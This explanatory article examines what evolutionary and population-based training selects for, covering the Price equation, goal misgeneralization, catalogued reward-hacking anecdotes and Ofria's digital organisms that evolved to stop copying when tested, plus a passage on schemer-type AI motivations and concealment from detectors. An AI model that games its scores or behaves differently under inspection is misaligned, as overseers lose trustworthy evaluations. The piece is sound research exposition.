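# What dispositions evolutionary and population-based training selects for in artificial agents

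## What does it mean for training to select a disposition?

In evolutionary training, a program runs a population of artificial agents, keeps those that score best or last longest, copies them with small changes, and repeats the process. The agents may be simulated animals, robot controllers, game-playing neural networks or chatbots with different instructions. Engineers have used this method since at least the 1970s. Because nobody writes the final agents' behaviour line by line, it is often surprising, and some of it is unwelcome. Agents may score well without doing the task, behave differently when tested, mislead other agents, damage rivals or live off others' work.

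A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, whether or not the agent represents it as a goal. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a paper on how selection shapes the tradeoffs that AI agents make, contrasts dispositions with responses that an agent works out from scratch each time. Both a simple reflex and a deliberate policy of lying can count as dispositions. The definition leaves out motive because selection gives very little evidence about it.

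### Variation, heredity and selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin required no particular mechanism of inheritance and thought that culture would serve as well as genes. Others have rephrased the list many times, but according to Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the core remains variation, heredity and differences in fitness. An agent's fitness is the number of copies or offspring it leaves relative to others.

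Software can meet these conditions with a few lines of code. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that copying a data structure in memory supplies heredity, random changes to its elements supply variation, and any rule that lets some copies persist while others vanish supplies selection. For a neural network, the inherited material is usually its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For an agent built on a language model, it may be only a paragraph of instructions.

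Philosophers have found exceptions to the list, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes one from Samir Okasha that matters for training. Parents with a trait can have many offspring, and offspring can generally resemble their parents, yet the trait can fail to spread if the parents with the most offspring are the ones whose offspring differ from them. A prompt has this problem if it earns a high score but loses its useful sentence whenever a program rewrites it.

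### One generation, step by step

The genetic algorithm is the most common evolutionary method. The version in *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), which bred neural networks to play Atari video games, runs roughly like this:

1. Create a population of networks with random parameters.
2. Let each network play, and record its result under the fitness function, a score that the experimenter writes and that determines which agents the program copies.
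3. Keep a fixed number of top scorers as parents and discard the rest (truncation selection).
4. Draw parents from that group, copy their parameters and add a little random noise. Whatever procedure changes a copy is the mutation operator.
5. Put one unchanged copy of the best network into the new generation (elitism), then return to step 2.

The traditional form, described in *A coevolutionary approach to deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), instead selects each agent as a parent with probability proportional to its score and recombines material from different parents. Although the loop is crude, in *Deep Neuroevolution* it turned networks with more than four million parameters into competitive Atari players in as few as tens of generations.

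Programmers often call the score itself "fitness", but an agent's score is different from the number of copies it can expect to leave. If the program draws parents evenly from the top twenty, the agents in second and twentieth place can expect equally many copies, however far apart their scores. Selection then favors only traits that help an agent reach the top twenty. A selection pressure is any feature of the environment or the scoring that makes some traits leave more copies than others, whether or not the experimenter intended or noticed it.

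Some evolving systems have no fitness function. Lehman and colleagues compare a fitness function to a horse breeder who mates the fastest horses, and contrast it with open-ended evolution, in which there is no target and digital organisms persist by replicating and competing for resources such as processor time or storage space. (*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have not settled on a full definition of open-endedness.) When there is a fitness function, one can ask whether the winning agents did what it was meant to select for, but without one, one can only ask what lasted. The same distinction separates breeder scenarios for AI, in which people control which systems get copied, from ecosystem scenarios, in which they do not.

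Several relatives of the genetic algorithm differ in what they copy and how they change it. Evolution strategies make many noisy copies of one set of parameters, move the original towards the copies that scored well, and repeat. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applied this method to training agents. Population-based training runs many learning agents in parallel, replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones, and alters the copies' training settings. In self-play, an agent plays against a copy of its current or earlier self and changes through ordinary learning. Prompt or code evolution copies a piece of text and has a language model rewrite it, as Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*.

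### The Price equation

George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, found a compact way to account for change in a population. In the form that Gardner (2020) gives in *Price's equation made clear*, it reads:

**change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)**

Here z is the value of a trait in a parent, for example 1 if the agent has it and 0 if it does not. w is the parent's relative fitness, its number of copies divided by the population's average, so w averages 1. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. E is the average over all parents, and Cov is covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together.

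The derivation starts with the offspring's average trait, E(w × (z + Δz)), in which each parent counts in proportion to the copies it leaves. Subtracting the parents' average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w × Δz). Since w averages 1, E(wz) − E(z) equals E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the definition of the covariance of w and z.

Cov(w, z) is the selection term, which is positive when agents with the trait leave more copies. E(w × Δz) is the transmission term, which measures any change in the trait during copying.

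Suppose half of a population of 100 agents has a trait. Agents with the trait leave 1.5 copies each on average, and the others leave 1. The next generation has 75 copies of agents with the trait and 50 of agents without it, so the trait's share is 75 out of 125, or 0.6. In the equation, average fitness is 1.25, so relative fitness is 1.2 with the trait and 0.8 without. E(wz) is half of 1.2, or 0.6, and subtracting the initial share of 0.5 leaves a selection term of 0.1. If copying is faithful, the transmission term is zero and the share rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With the same fitnesses, it reaches 0.69 in the second generation, 0.77 in the third, and about 0.98 by the tenth.

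If every agent instead has the same fitness, and the mutation operator adds the trait to one in five copies of agents that lack it and never removes it, the selection term is zero. The transmission term is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, and the share again rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Someone who knew only the starting and final shares could not tell the two cases apart. The terms can also cancel. In the first example, a mutation operator that removed the trait from one in six copies of its carriers would hold the share at 0.5 for that generation, although selection favoured the trait throughout. Gaussian noise on a network's parameters has no obvious bias toward particular behaviours, but a language model that rewrites prompts may well have one, such as a tendency to make instructions longer and more careful.

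Chance also changes the share. If a population of 20 has no selection or mutation bias, and the program draws each new agent's parent at random, a share of 0.5 typically moves by about 0.11 in one generation (one standard deviation). Chance alone can therefore easily raise it to 0.6. In a population of 2,000, the typical move is about 0.01. Biologists call these chance changes drift. Gardner removes drift from the equation by letting w stand for the average number of copies an agent would leave across all possible outcomes.

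Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have compared the Price equation to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side, which is true by definition and predicts nothing. Gardner agrees that the equation makes no predictions, but argues that it is valuable because it defines selection in full generality. That definition is enough for interpreting experiments on evolved agents, since it shows what must be ruled out before a change in behaviour can be attributed to selection.

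### Behaviour and inner goals

A positive selection term still does not establish that the trait itself helped. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, gives the example of the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. The two traits spread together, so there was selection *of* both, but selection *for* pumping only, because pumping helped animals survive and the noise did not. The noise is a correlated trait, meaning that it changes under selection because it is tied to another trait that selection favours. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini had argued that natural selection cannot distinguish between traits that always occur together. Sober answers that this is an ordinary causal question, which an experiment can settle by muffling the sound without changing the pumping, then doing the reverse, and seeing which animals suffer.

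Inner goals are harder to select for, because two different goals can cause the same successful behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. These agents learned by gradient training, which adjusts one network step by step towards higher reward, rather than by evolution of a population. But the same ambiguity arises with any training method that scores behaviour.

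The Price equation makes this point precise. If half of a population seeks coins and the other half goes right, in a world where every coin is on the right, both halves earn the same scores and leave the same number of copies. The covariance between fitness and inner goal is then zero for as long as the coins stay on the right. Which goal becomes dominant depends on the starting mix, the mutation operator and luck. In practice the two goals will seldom be exactly tied, and Langosco and colleagues expect the proxy to have an advantage when it is simpler to learn or gives more frequent feedback than the intended goal. They give humans as an example, because evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced creatures who care more about food and love than about reproducing.

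An essay on AI training, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, extends this to more capable systems. It describes different motivations that could all earn the highest score. A "fitness-seeker" wants the reward, or wants to be selected. A "schemer" has some other long-term goal, and performs well because being selected will give it the power to achieve that goal. A "kludge" is a patchwork of narrow habits that happen to cover the training tasks. If the scoring is flawed, the motivation that the developers intended does worse than any of these, because it passes up points that the flaw makes available. According to the essay, the intended motivation could still win, because training rarely pushes behaviour all the way to the optimum, so much depends on which motivations were likely to form in the first place. Its follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection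 model*, acknowledges that the model omits the AI's own reflection, which may change its motivations and may even be the main influence on them.

Present evidence suggests that better observation could close only part of the gap. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof by Bellot and colleagues that there are strict limits on inferring goals from behaviour, which depend on how far the agent's internal model of the world differs from the real environment. Language models add another difficulty because their objective may come from the prompt. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that when a model deceives in pursuit of an objective it has just been given, the deception can be explained without supposing that the model has an objective of its own. Its authors knew of no experiment that solves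 this problem.

Even very simple organisms raise the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* discusses ocean bacteria whose internal magnets steer them along the Earth's field, down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. Fred Dretske asked whether the magnets' function is to indicate safe sediment or merely magnetic north, and found that the bacteria's history of selection supports either answer. But one can establish that the bacteria are disposed to follow the field, and predict what they will do near a bar magnet, without deciding what the magnets are for.

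### Telling a disposition from a trick

An evolved agent may do something striking because of a quirk in one simulator, or because one lineage got lucky. The behaviour should also appear in settings that played no part in the selection before we call it a disposition. Moving the coin provides such a test, but the result needs careful interpretation, because the agents might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level instead of simply moving right. Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured "move right". In another of their games, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and trained where keys were scarce. These agents seem to have a real tendency to collect keys, because in new mazes with plenty of keys they routinely gathered every key before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys earned them nothing.

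Training conditions can also change what transfers. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the CoinRun result, found that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere.

A single new setting is weak evidence of a disposition if researchers chose it because it produced the behaviour. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Propensity Inference*. Suppose a team threatens an AI with replacement and adjusts the scenario until the AI misbehaves. If the team then removes the threat and misbehaviour drops, the drop shows little about self-preservation. Some drop was likely anyway, because the team had tuned everything else around the version with the threat. Järviniemi and colleagues instead tuned scenarios on random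 combinations of conditions, then varied each condition independently and measured how the rate of misbehaviour changed. They did this for 23 language models in 11 environments. Conditions that ought to matter to a strategic agent, such as a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals, explained about as much of the behaviour as conditions with no such significance.

Repeating training in independent runs, each with its own random seed, guards against mistaking luck for selection. Agents within a run are related and may all descend from one founder, so a thousand agents with the same habit can amount to a single observation. For this reason, Pilgrim and colleagues count runs rather than agents. Langosco and colleagues likewise checked that their agents' misplaced goals recurred across several training seeds.

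Neither transfer nor repetition across runs shows that selection produced a disposition, since a biased mutation operator would push every run the same way. Showing this requires a control that keeps copying and mutation but removes selection, as Pilgrim and colleagues did by replacing agents at random. Artificial-life researchers have long used a version of this control called the neutral shadow model. In Ecolab, a simulated ecology, a shadow population receives the same changes in numbers as the real one, but shuffled at random among its species so that none has a lasting advantage. Other Ecolab studies had counted a species as a success at a threshold of 10 individuals. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that the real and shadow populations looked nearly the same between 10 and 50 individuals, and that adaptation was the likely explanation only above 50.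 A habit that is just as common without selection may still be a stable disposition that transfers, but it came from the starting agents, the mutation operator or chance.

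## Why do evolved agents exploit their scores and simulators?

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Evolved agents have done this since at least the 1990s, but for a long time the stories spread mainly by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues collected them by writing to mailing lists for people who evolve software and robots. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, most of them told by the scientists who ran the experiments.

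The failures in the collection came from two kinds of mistake. In some cases, the score rewarded something the experimenter did not want. In others, the score was sensible, but an error in the simulated world let agents earn it too easily.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, whose bodies and nervous systems changed together. To breed walkers, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. Some added a somersault, which carried them farther. This behavior exploited the score rather than an error in the physics, since a real tower would also move sideways as it fell. Sims prevented it by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so the energy stored in its starting posture no longer counted.

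Peter Krcah had similar trouble twice while breeding creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but it occasionally produced a tall tower that stood still, because a tower's centre of gravity is already high. Krcah therefore changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so that a motionless tower gained nothing from its height.

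In the next experiments, some scores rose almost tenfold. The creatures that earned them were again extremely tall, with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. At the start of the test, each creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first. This swung the foot, which was the block used for scoring, high into the air. Krcah's patch had removed one advantage of being tall but left another, so a more elaborate trick replaced the lazy tower. A patch can even add a new selection pressure. When a filter tested digital organisms for copying themselves too fast, some stopped copying whenever they were tested.

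Programs evolve similar shortcuts. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code, giving more offspring to versions that pass more tests. Lehman and colleagues describe a trial on a faulty sorting program in which the tests checked whether the output was in order. The evolved version always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. When another score limited processor use, programs evolved that slept forever, which uses no processor time.

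In another GenProg experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and with nothing left to compare, the test gave that program and all of its peers a perfect score. This is a scoring failure, but weak evidence of selection for deleting files. If every program has a perfect score, the one that deleted the files leaves no more copies than the others, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero. Returning an empty list, by contrast, can spread by selection because it raises only the score of the program that does it.

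Some scores fail because the experts who write them leave out what seems too obvious to mention. One evolved optical system was twice as good on its formal specification as designs from an earlier optimisation study, but it contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. William Punch, working with physicists, searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and got a solution that put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists patched their energy model to forbid this, the next solutions broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

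### Errors in the simulated world

Sims's physics simulator calculated motion in short time steps, at first using Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. The resulting errors are small for ordinary movement but can build up when something moves fast. Some creatures bred for swimming twitched small body parts very quickly, gained energy from the accumulated errors and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some creatures bred for jumping knocked two corners of their bodies together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims repaired these faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that were consistent with the simulated physics.

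Nick Cheney and colleagues found a subtler error while evolving soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how long a time step it could use for each robot. It gave longer steps to robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. Over the generations, the robots shrank to only a few cells. The time steps became so long that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the floor before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which gave the robot extra energy. By repeating this cycle, the robots vibrated and drifted rapidly across the ground.

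The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted the calculation of the time step so that cells sank less. The shortcut for saving computer time had selected for small bodies, although nobody meant it to affect the robots' shape. The same system also produced a robot that crawls like an inchworm, using opposed groups of muscle, and one that gallops rather like a horse on limbs stiffened with bone-like material.

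Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment failed much faster. Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop aircraft when they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good controller stops the aircraft while keeping the force on the aircraft and pilot low. Controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They created a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no force on the aircraft or pilot.

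The highest-scoring exploit in the collection comes from Q*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained a network on the game with a simple evolution strategy, using 798 copies in each round and moving towards the best 50. In one of three long training runs with these settings, the agent completed the first level and then jumped about, apparently at random, while the platforms blinked and its score rose rapidly. According to Lehman and colleagues, the agent raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million by exploiting a bug unknown even to the game's original developers, who had made a different version.

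Selection favoured the bug less strongly than the size of that score suggests. Chrabaszcz and colleagues weighted the copies by rank, so the best copy in a round contributed about 8% of the total weight whether it won by one point or by a million. The behaviour was also unreliable. When they tested the finished network 30 times, varying only how long it waited before starting to play, it scored low in 22 of the tests. If a disposition is a stable tendency across situations, this agent barely has a disposition to exploit the bug.

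It can be hard to tell whether the score or the simulator is at fault, as with another trick an agent found in Q*bert. The agent jumped off the platforms to lure an enemy into following it, collected points for the kill, and repeated this indefinitely. Lehman and colleagues attribute the trick to a known bug that keeps the game from counting the agent's fall as a lost life. In the original account by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent loses a life but earns enough points to win it back. If that is right, the game worked as designed and the fault lay in using its points as the score.

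*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel, gathers 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. It makes the same distinction between flawed scores and flawed environments but calls it fuzzy, because the score and the environment together define the task. In one case, the simulator was itself a neural network. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate the video game Doom, then used an evolution strategy to tune a small controller inside the imitation. The controller learned to move in ways that stopped the imitated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which happens in the real game.

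Evolving circuits on real hardware removes the simulator's errors, but flaws in the score can still be exploited. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve physical circuits that produced a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors a designer would normally use to set the frequency. Some high-scoring circuits were actually radio receivers that used the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. The score rewarded any output, including noise, and was based on a sample of only two milliseconds, during which the amplified signals looked steady enough.

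None of these agents needed a general tendency to look for loopholes. Sims's towers were disposed to fall over, and would have done so on any ground with gravity. The swimmers were disposed to twitch, and would have done so in accurately simulated water too, but without getting far. "Reward hacking" describes how a behaviour relates to the experimenter's purpose, so the same behaviour can stop being a hack when the purpose changes.

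### Why exploits often come first

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots with two wheels and two light sensors to reach a light. Evolution set the strength of the connections between the sensors and the wheels. It could have produced a textbook design, in which each sensor connects to the wheel on the opposite side, so that the wheel farther from the light turns faster and the robot steers towards the light. Many of the robots used other methods, such as reversing into the light or approaching it in a series of lopsided spins.

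According to Lehman and colleagues, Watson and Ficici found that an extremely large part of the space of possible connection strengths made a robot spin. The textbook design needed a delicate balance and filled only a tiny part, so a search that starts at random is far more likely to find spinning. Spinning also kept working at high motor speeds, coped better with small differences between robots, and left robots stuck in corners less often.

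The same reasoning applies to exploits, although this was not reward hacking, since the robots did reach the light. Suppose one random candidate in 1,000 contains an exploit and one in 100,000 contains the intended solution. A program that tests 100 new candidates per generation will take about 10 generations, on average, to find the exploit and about 1,000 to find the intended solution. It will find the exploit first 99% of the time, even if the intended solution would eventually score higher.

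Evolution is better than random sampling because it builds on partial successes, but this can also favour an exploit. A uniform tower of height *h* that topples without sliding moves its centre *h*/2 sideways. Over ten seconds its average speed is *h*/20, so every small increase in height raises the score. Walking raises the score only when several limbs push in a useful order. Once most of the population are towers, a shorter creature with half-working legs will probably score worse than its relatives and leave no offspring.

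Ordinary mediocre behaviour becomes entrenched in the same way. In Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, most of the runs by Chrabaszcz and colleagues settled on diving to the bottom and firing left and right until the oxygen ran out. This strategy exploited no flaw in the game, but it was easy to reach and scored far better than random play, and no similar strategy scored higher.

If the explanation is right, changing the range of possible solutions should change the number of exploits, even if the score stays the same. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that programs evolved by language models showed more frequent and subtler reward hacking when the models could rewrite whole files than when they made small edits. A large search, with many copies playing at once, can also find rare exploits. The Q*bert bug must have been hard to find, since decades of human play had missed it and it appeared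 in only one of three long runs with the same settings.

### Surprising solutions that worked

Some of the strangest results in the collection were successes. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could quickly find a new way of walking after an injury. They used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method that keeps the best solution of each type instead of a single overall winner. They sorted the ways of walking into types by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that the type in which no foot ever touched the ground would stay empty, but evolution filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

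In an earlier experiment by David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen, a bug disabled the main motor of a simulated robot arm. This made reaching a target harder, and the arm took five times as many generations as before to learn the task. It learned to turn without the motor by moving its elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round.

Researchers sometimes disagree about which surprising behaviours are failures. Lehman and colleagues include elbow walking among the legitimate solutions in their collection. Dharna and colleagues compare it to a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips with its feet in the air, and they call the humanoid's sliding an exploit. The researchers who ran the humanoid experiment had removed the rule that ended a trial when the robot fell, to see what would evolve without it.

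Two further cases show that whether a shortcut counts as a success or a failure depends on the experimenter's question. Some digital organisms were rewarded for following a trail of nutrients and penalised for stepping off it, but they could not sense where it ended. In one run, they evolved a step counter that stopped them exactly at the end, which counts as an elegant success. In another experiment, networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but the researchers had accidentally presented the two in strict alternation. The winning networks ignored the objects and reversed whatever had happened last time. This counts as a failure because the experiment was about learning, and the researchers fixed it by randomising the order. Both agents relied on a regularity in their surroundings, and a fixed step count would presumably fail on a trail of a different length.

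A solution can be legitimate and still be one that nobody would want in a deployed system. The same category in the collection includes robots that evolved to signal "food" when they were near poison.

### How common is exploitation?

Lehman and colleagues call their collection a "greatest hits", and it can't be used to estimate how often exploits occur. People submitted stories because they were surprising, the editors selected from those, and nobody counted the runs in which agents did as intended. Journal papers, by contrast, underreport exploits, because researchers who discover one usually fix it, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. The variety of their cases supports this, since the same kinds of failure occurred in swimming creatures, circuits, lenses and sorting programs across several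 decades. They proposed a survey of people in the field to find out how common it is. Dharna and colleagues added 16 newly documented cases in 2026, but they also collected only surprises and did not count uneventful runs.

GenProg is an exception, because other researchers checked its output systematically. Its developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in real software. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that for 37 of the 55, none of the reported repairs gave the right output even on the test inputs. Some tests had checked only whether the program finished without signalling an error. The other 18 defects had repairs that passed the tests, but GenProg had repaired only 2 of them correctly. Of the 110 repairs that passed, 104 only removed functionality, for example by deleting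 a line or making the program return early. Some of these introduced new security holes.

The same study gives reasons to doubt that selection was responsible. Most defects came with only one failing test, so a candidate repair either passed everything or scored no better than the original program, and selection had no partial successes to build on. A related system, RSRepair, searched at random instead of evolving its repairs, and 37 of its 44 passing repairs also only removed functionality. Qi and colleagues wrote a program called Kali that could do nothing except remove functionality. It produced passing repairs for 27 defects, against GenProg's 18, and correct ones for 3, against GenProg's 2.

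GenProg produced no repairs when it was run again with stronger tests, probably because its search was close to random and there were few correct repairs to find. Another repair system, with a richer set of possible changes, could express correct repairs for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could express only 3 of those repairs. The stronger tests removed the exploits but did not make correct repairs easier to find.

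*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) audited systems that evolve programs with language models and found that three of five scoring programs accepted entries that skipped most of the task. For robots, *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) introduces a tool that records every step of a simulated trial, looks for impossible contacts, and replays the trial with one simulation setting changed. In one trial, a can accelerated from 0.2 to 22 metres per second with no part of the robot touching it. Errors like this made robots fail at tasks they would otherwise have completed. These robots had not evolved to use the errors, but the same kind of audit could show how much of an evolved robot's score depends on bad physics. Comparable counts for evolved creatures and robots still seem to be missing.

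Any such count would depend heavily on the precautions taken. For *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), researchers rebuilt a small two-wheeled robot in a simulator and verified each component before evolving anything. They scored only the time robots spent over food, because a bonus for signalling would have made the signal part of the goal. The paper also cites work by Nick Jakobi and colleagues, who found that careful validation and suitable noise narrow the gap between simulated and real robots. Noise helps because a trick that needs exact positions or timings stops working when these vary from trial to trial. Noise would help much less against Sims's falling towers, which needed only height and gravity.

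## Can selection teach agents to hide from a test?

Selection can produce hiding when failing a test prevents an agent from leaving descendants, and when the agent can pass without giving up the behaviour the test is meant to catch. The best-known case in software comes from an experiment by Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, who was trying to prevent digital organisms from getting faster. The organisms evolved to stop copying whenever a filter tested them.

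### Ofria's digital organisms

The organisms were strings of computer commands that copied themselves, with occasional mutations, in a program called Avida. Zimmer (2005) explained in the magazine *Discover* that Avida supplies organisms with numbers and that they reproduce faster if they process these numbers, for example by adding two together.

Ofria wanted to know how populations cope with a high mutation rate. A lineage can do better by performing tasks that speed up its copying, or by becoming robust, so that mutations harm it less. To study robustness alone, Ofria tried to block every mutation that increased speed. According to Lehman and colleagues, the system paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted mutants that replicated faster than their parents and let the rest stay in the population.

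Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same numbers. The organisms had evolved to recognise those numbers and stop replicating when they received them. Because the filter deleted only mutants that were faster than their parents, a mutant that did not replicate in the test could pass. It then copied itself at full speed in the main population, where the numbers were different.

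Neither account identifies the mutations responsible, but the filter suggests a likely route. If a mutation makes a program stall on the test numbers, the mutant passes because it is no faster than its parent, though the stall gives it no advantage at first. If a descendant then acquires a mutation for faster replication, it passes too, whereas a program without the stall would be deleted for the same mutation. The two mutations then spread together, which would explain why replication rates were flat before they rose. Such programs also seem able to evolve a way to recognise a number. In another Avida experiment that Zimmer describes, organisms evolved a routine for comparing two binary numbers digit by digit in 23 of 50 runs when simpler operations also earned rewards.

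Ofria next randomised the test inputs to match those in the main environment. This helped, but the organisms kept getting faster because they now performed the speed-enhancing tasks at random, only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and it still gained from the task afterwards in the main population.

The fix that finally worked was to track replication rates along each lineage in the real environment and eliminate any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms were now measured in the same place where faster replication benefited them, so they had no separate test in which to hide their speed. They could escape elimination only by not getting faster, as Ofria had intended.

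Lehman and colleagues present this as an anecdote and do not report the number of runs. Zimmer's earlier version, which quotes Ofria, ends before the random inputs were introduced. In that version, the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test rather than stopping replication. Either response would have passed the test, but a check for unusually slow copying would have easily caught a mutant that stopped replicating. The sequence of repairs is better evidence than the first observation alone, because if the organisms had stalled for some unrelated reason, changing the test inputs should not have changed how they passed.

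### A model of selection under inspection

A small model shows why acting at random can pay. Its numbers are an illustration and do not come from Avida.

Suppose an organism does the forbidden task with probability *p* whenever it has the opportunity. It faces one test, just after the mutation that gave it this tendency, and passes if it happens not to do the task, which has probability 1 − *p*. Ofria's system tested organisms only when they mutated, so let the descendants be exact copies that face no further tests. In each of the next nine generations the lineage multiplies by 1 + *p*. An organism that never does the task just replaces itself, and one that always does it doubles. The expected number of descendants is

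**N(p) = (1 − p) × (1 + p)⁹**

| Probability of doing the task | Chance of passing the test | Descendants if it passes | Expected descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 38 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 198 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 323 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 512 | 0 |

N is largest where the slope of its logarithm is zero. This gives 9/(1 + *p*) = 1/(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.8. An organism with this value can expect about 40 times as many descendants as one that never does the task, even though it fails the test four times out of five, because the few that pass leave enough descendants to make up for the failures. A single mutant of this kind would probably disappear, but a population that keeps producing them will eventually produce one that passes.

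The result depends heavily on how rare the test is. With three independent tests in the nine generations, the best *p* falls to 0.5 and the advantage shrinks from 40-fold to about 5-fold. With a test in every generation, the lineage multiplies by (1 − *p*)(1 + *p*) = 1 − *p*² per generation. This is less than 1 for any *p* above zero, so the best policy is never to do the task.

An organism that could recognise the test would always pass and double in every generation, leaving 512 descendants, about 13 times as many as the best random strategy. This is consistent with what happened in Avida, where organisms recognised the test while its inputs were fixed and switched to random strategies only after Ofria randomised them. The model assumes that recognition carries no fitness penalty and that mutation can produce it, but neither is guaranteed.

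### When hiding pays

Agents can evolve to hide from a test only if they can tell it apart from the rest of their lives, or if it comes so rarely that it is worth risking. The behaviour they hide must also bring enough benefit outside the test to outweigh the losses. Finally, mutation must be able to change *when* an agent does something, and offspring must inherit the change. If Ofria's organisms could only have done a task always or never, randomising the inputs would probably have been enough to stop them hiding.

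Agents can evolve to hide from a test that follows a predictable schedule, even without an input that lets them recognise it. *Phenotypic-dependent variability and the emergence of tolerance in bacterial populations* (Camacho Mateu, Sireci and Muñoz, 2021) analyses an experiment in which Fridman and colleagues exposed *Escherichia coli* to a high dose of the antibiotic ampicillin for three, five or eight hours in every 23-hour cycle. The drug kills cells when they try to reproduce, so dormant cells survive it, but a cell that stays dormant too long loses time it could spend multiplying. After about ten cycles, the average time that cells stayed dormant roughly matched the length of the exposure.

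Fridman and colleagues ran only two populations for each length of exposure. But *Evolution of Bacterial Tolerance Under Antibiotic Treatment* also reports that reversing three of the mutations restored the ancestral dormancy time, which is direct evidence that mutations caused the change. The match was imperfect, since some cells stayed dormant far longer than the antibiotic lasted. Camacho Mateu and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation by assuming that cells with longer dormancy have more variable offspring. Their result illustrates how the form of a hiding strategy depends on the available variation as well as on the test.

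Training present-day AI models against a detector can also select for concealment, if behaviour that the detector misses continues to earn reward.

### Weeds that pass for crops

Farmers have applied a similar filter to weeds for thousands of years. Someone weeding by hand pulls up the plants that look wrong, so weeds that look more like the crop leave more seed. The Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed in the 1930s that this selection had made some weeds resemble crops, and the process is now called Vavilovian mimicry. *Vavilovian Mimicry* (McElroy, 2014) calls the crop the model, the weed the mimic, and whatever tells them apart the operator, which may be a person, an animal or a machine.

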